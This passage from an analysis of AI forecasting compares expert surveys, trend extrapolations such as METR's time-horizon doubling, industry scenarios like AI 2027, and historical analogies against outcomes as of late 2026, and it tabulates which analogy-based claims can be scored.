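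*AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search, so one could argue that AI did not solve this problem alone. The survey's forecast would still have missed, because the Navier-Stokes solution had come two months earlier. Under the Tauri Group's 30% rule, any date from about 2042 to 2058 would have counted as a hit.

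The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of AI experts had more recent evidence but was still too cautious. In 2025 its median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

Trend extrapolation also underestimated the pace of progress, but by less. CBMM's *Advice for a (young) investigator in the first and last days*, a 2025 talk at an MIT research center, extended METR's finding that time horizons were doubling about every seven months. It forecast that models would have an even chance of completing a full day's intellectual work in early 2027. Claude Opus 4.6 passed that mark on METR's software tasks in February 2026, about a year early, with an estimated time horizon of 870 minutes. That estimate is rough because METR had few tasks that long, but the fitted trend had also reached 446 minutes by then, close to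 an eight-hour day.

The trend forecast was off by about half of its length, and the researchers' forecast by almost nine-tenths. The comparison isn't fair because the forecasts were for different questions, but the result fits the pattern in audits and cost forecasts, where simple trends are usually more accurate than experts.

People closest to the industry have often forecast faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in April 2025, described superhuman AI arriving within a few years. According to the technology company Apolo, two of the scenario's authors graded their predictions for 2025 and found that progress on the numerical measures had run at about 65% of the pace they expected. At that pace, an event they expected in two years would take about three. They judged that most of their qualitative predictions had come true.

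AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five public predictions as true or false by September 2026. The prediction that AI would win an Olympiad gold medal came true. The four that failed were that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021, and that by the end of 2025 it would write 90% of code, join the workforce as agents, and be smarter than any human. These results can't give a reliable failure rate, because there are only five of them and the site picked predictions that had drawn a lot of attention.

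Three of the four failed predictions were about AI replacing or joining people at work, and the successful one was about a test score. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a similar split in a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked on *AI 2027*. They judge the essay remarkably accurate about what the technology would do by 2026 but mostly wrong about its effects on society. This supports their view that capability and adoption move at different speeds. However, predictions about work that have missed their dates can still come true.

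### Which analogies can be scored?

The table lists the main precedents, with the most specific claim that someone has drawn from each.

| Precedent | Claim | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet in 1995 or 1996 | Adoption and returns will grow | No date | Too vague to score |
| Dot-com bubble | Share prices may crash | No date | Too vague to score |
| Electricity | The world in 2027 will look much as it did in 2025 | 2027 | Open |
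| Electricity | AI won't clearly beat trained people at forecasting or persuasion | No date | Open |
| Industrial Revolution | Even chance of full automation | 2040 | Open |
| Farming and industry | Output will double in weeks or months | About 2100 | Open |
| Human evolution | One AI system could pull far ahead of all others | No date | Has not happened |
| Davidson's four classes | 8% chance of AGI | 2036 | Open |
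| Mathematics | AI will match the best AI researchers | About 2028 | Open |
| Mathematics | AI will match the best experts in every field | 2030 | Open |

No dated claim about AI based on an analogy has yet reached its date, so the only forecasts scored so far come from trends, experts and individual pundits. Some of the dates in the table also come mostly from the forecaster's judgment. Erdil's 2040 is one example, since the Industrial Revolution gives no date for AI.

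When the forecast dates arrive, people may disagree about whether the forecasts were right. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people may not know whether someone has built AGI, even afterward, because the term is too imprecise. Davidson's definition helps, but people could still dispute what counts as "virtually any cognitive task." Aaronson complains that skeptics keep naming an achievement that would change their minds, then naming another once AI has managed it.

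It is also hard to judge a probability from a single outcome. If AGI arrives by 2036, Davidson's 8% will look too low, but events with an 8% chance happen about one time in twelve. If it doesn't arrive, that will count heavily against Patel but only very slightly favor a forecast of, say, 3% over Davidson's 8%.

Narayanan and Kapoor said that the world in 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025", and this will be the first of the forecasts that can be checked. Some coders already work very differently and most nurses don't, so both sides will be able to find examples that support them. A forecast of the share of working hours in which people use AI, or of growth in output per hour, would be much easier to settle.
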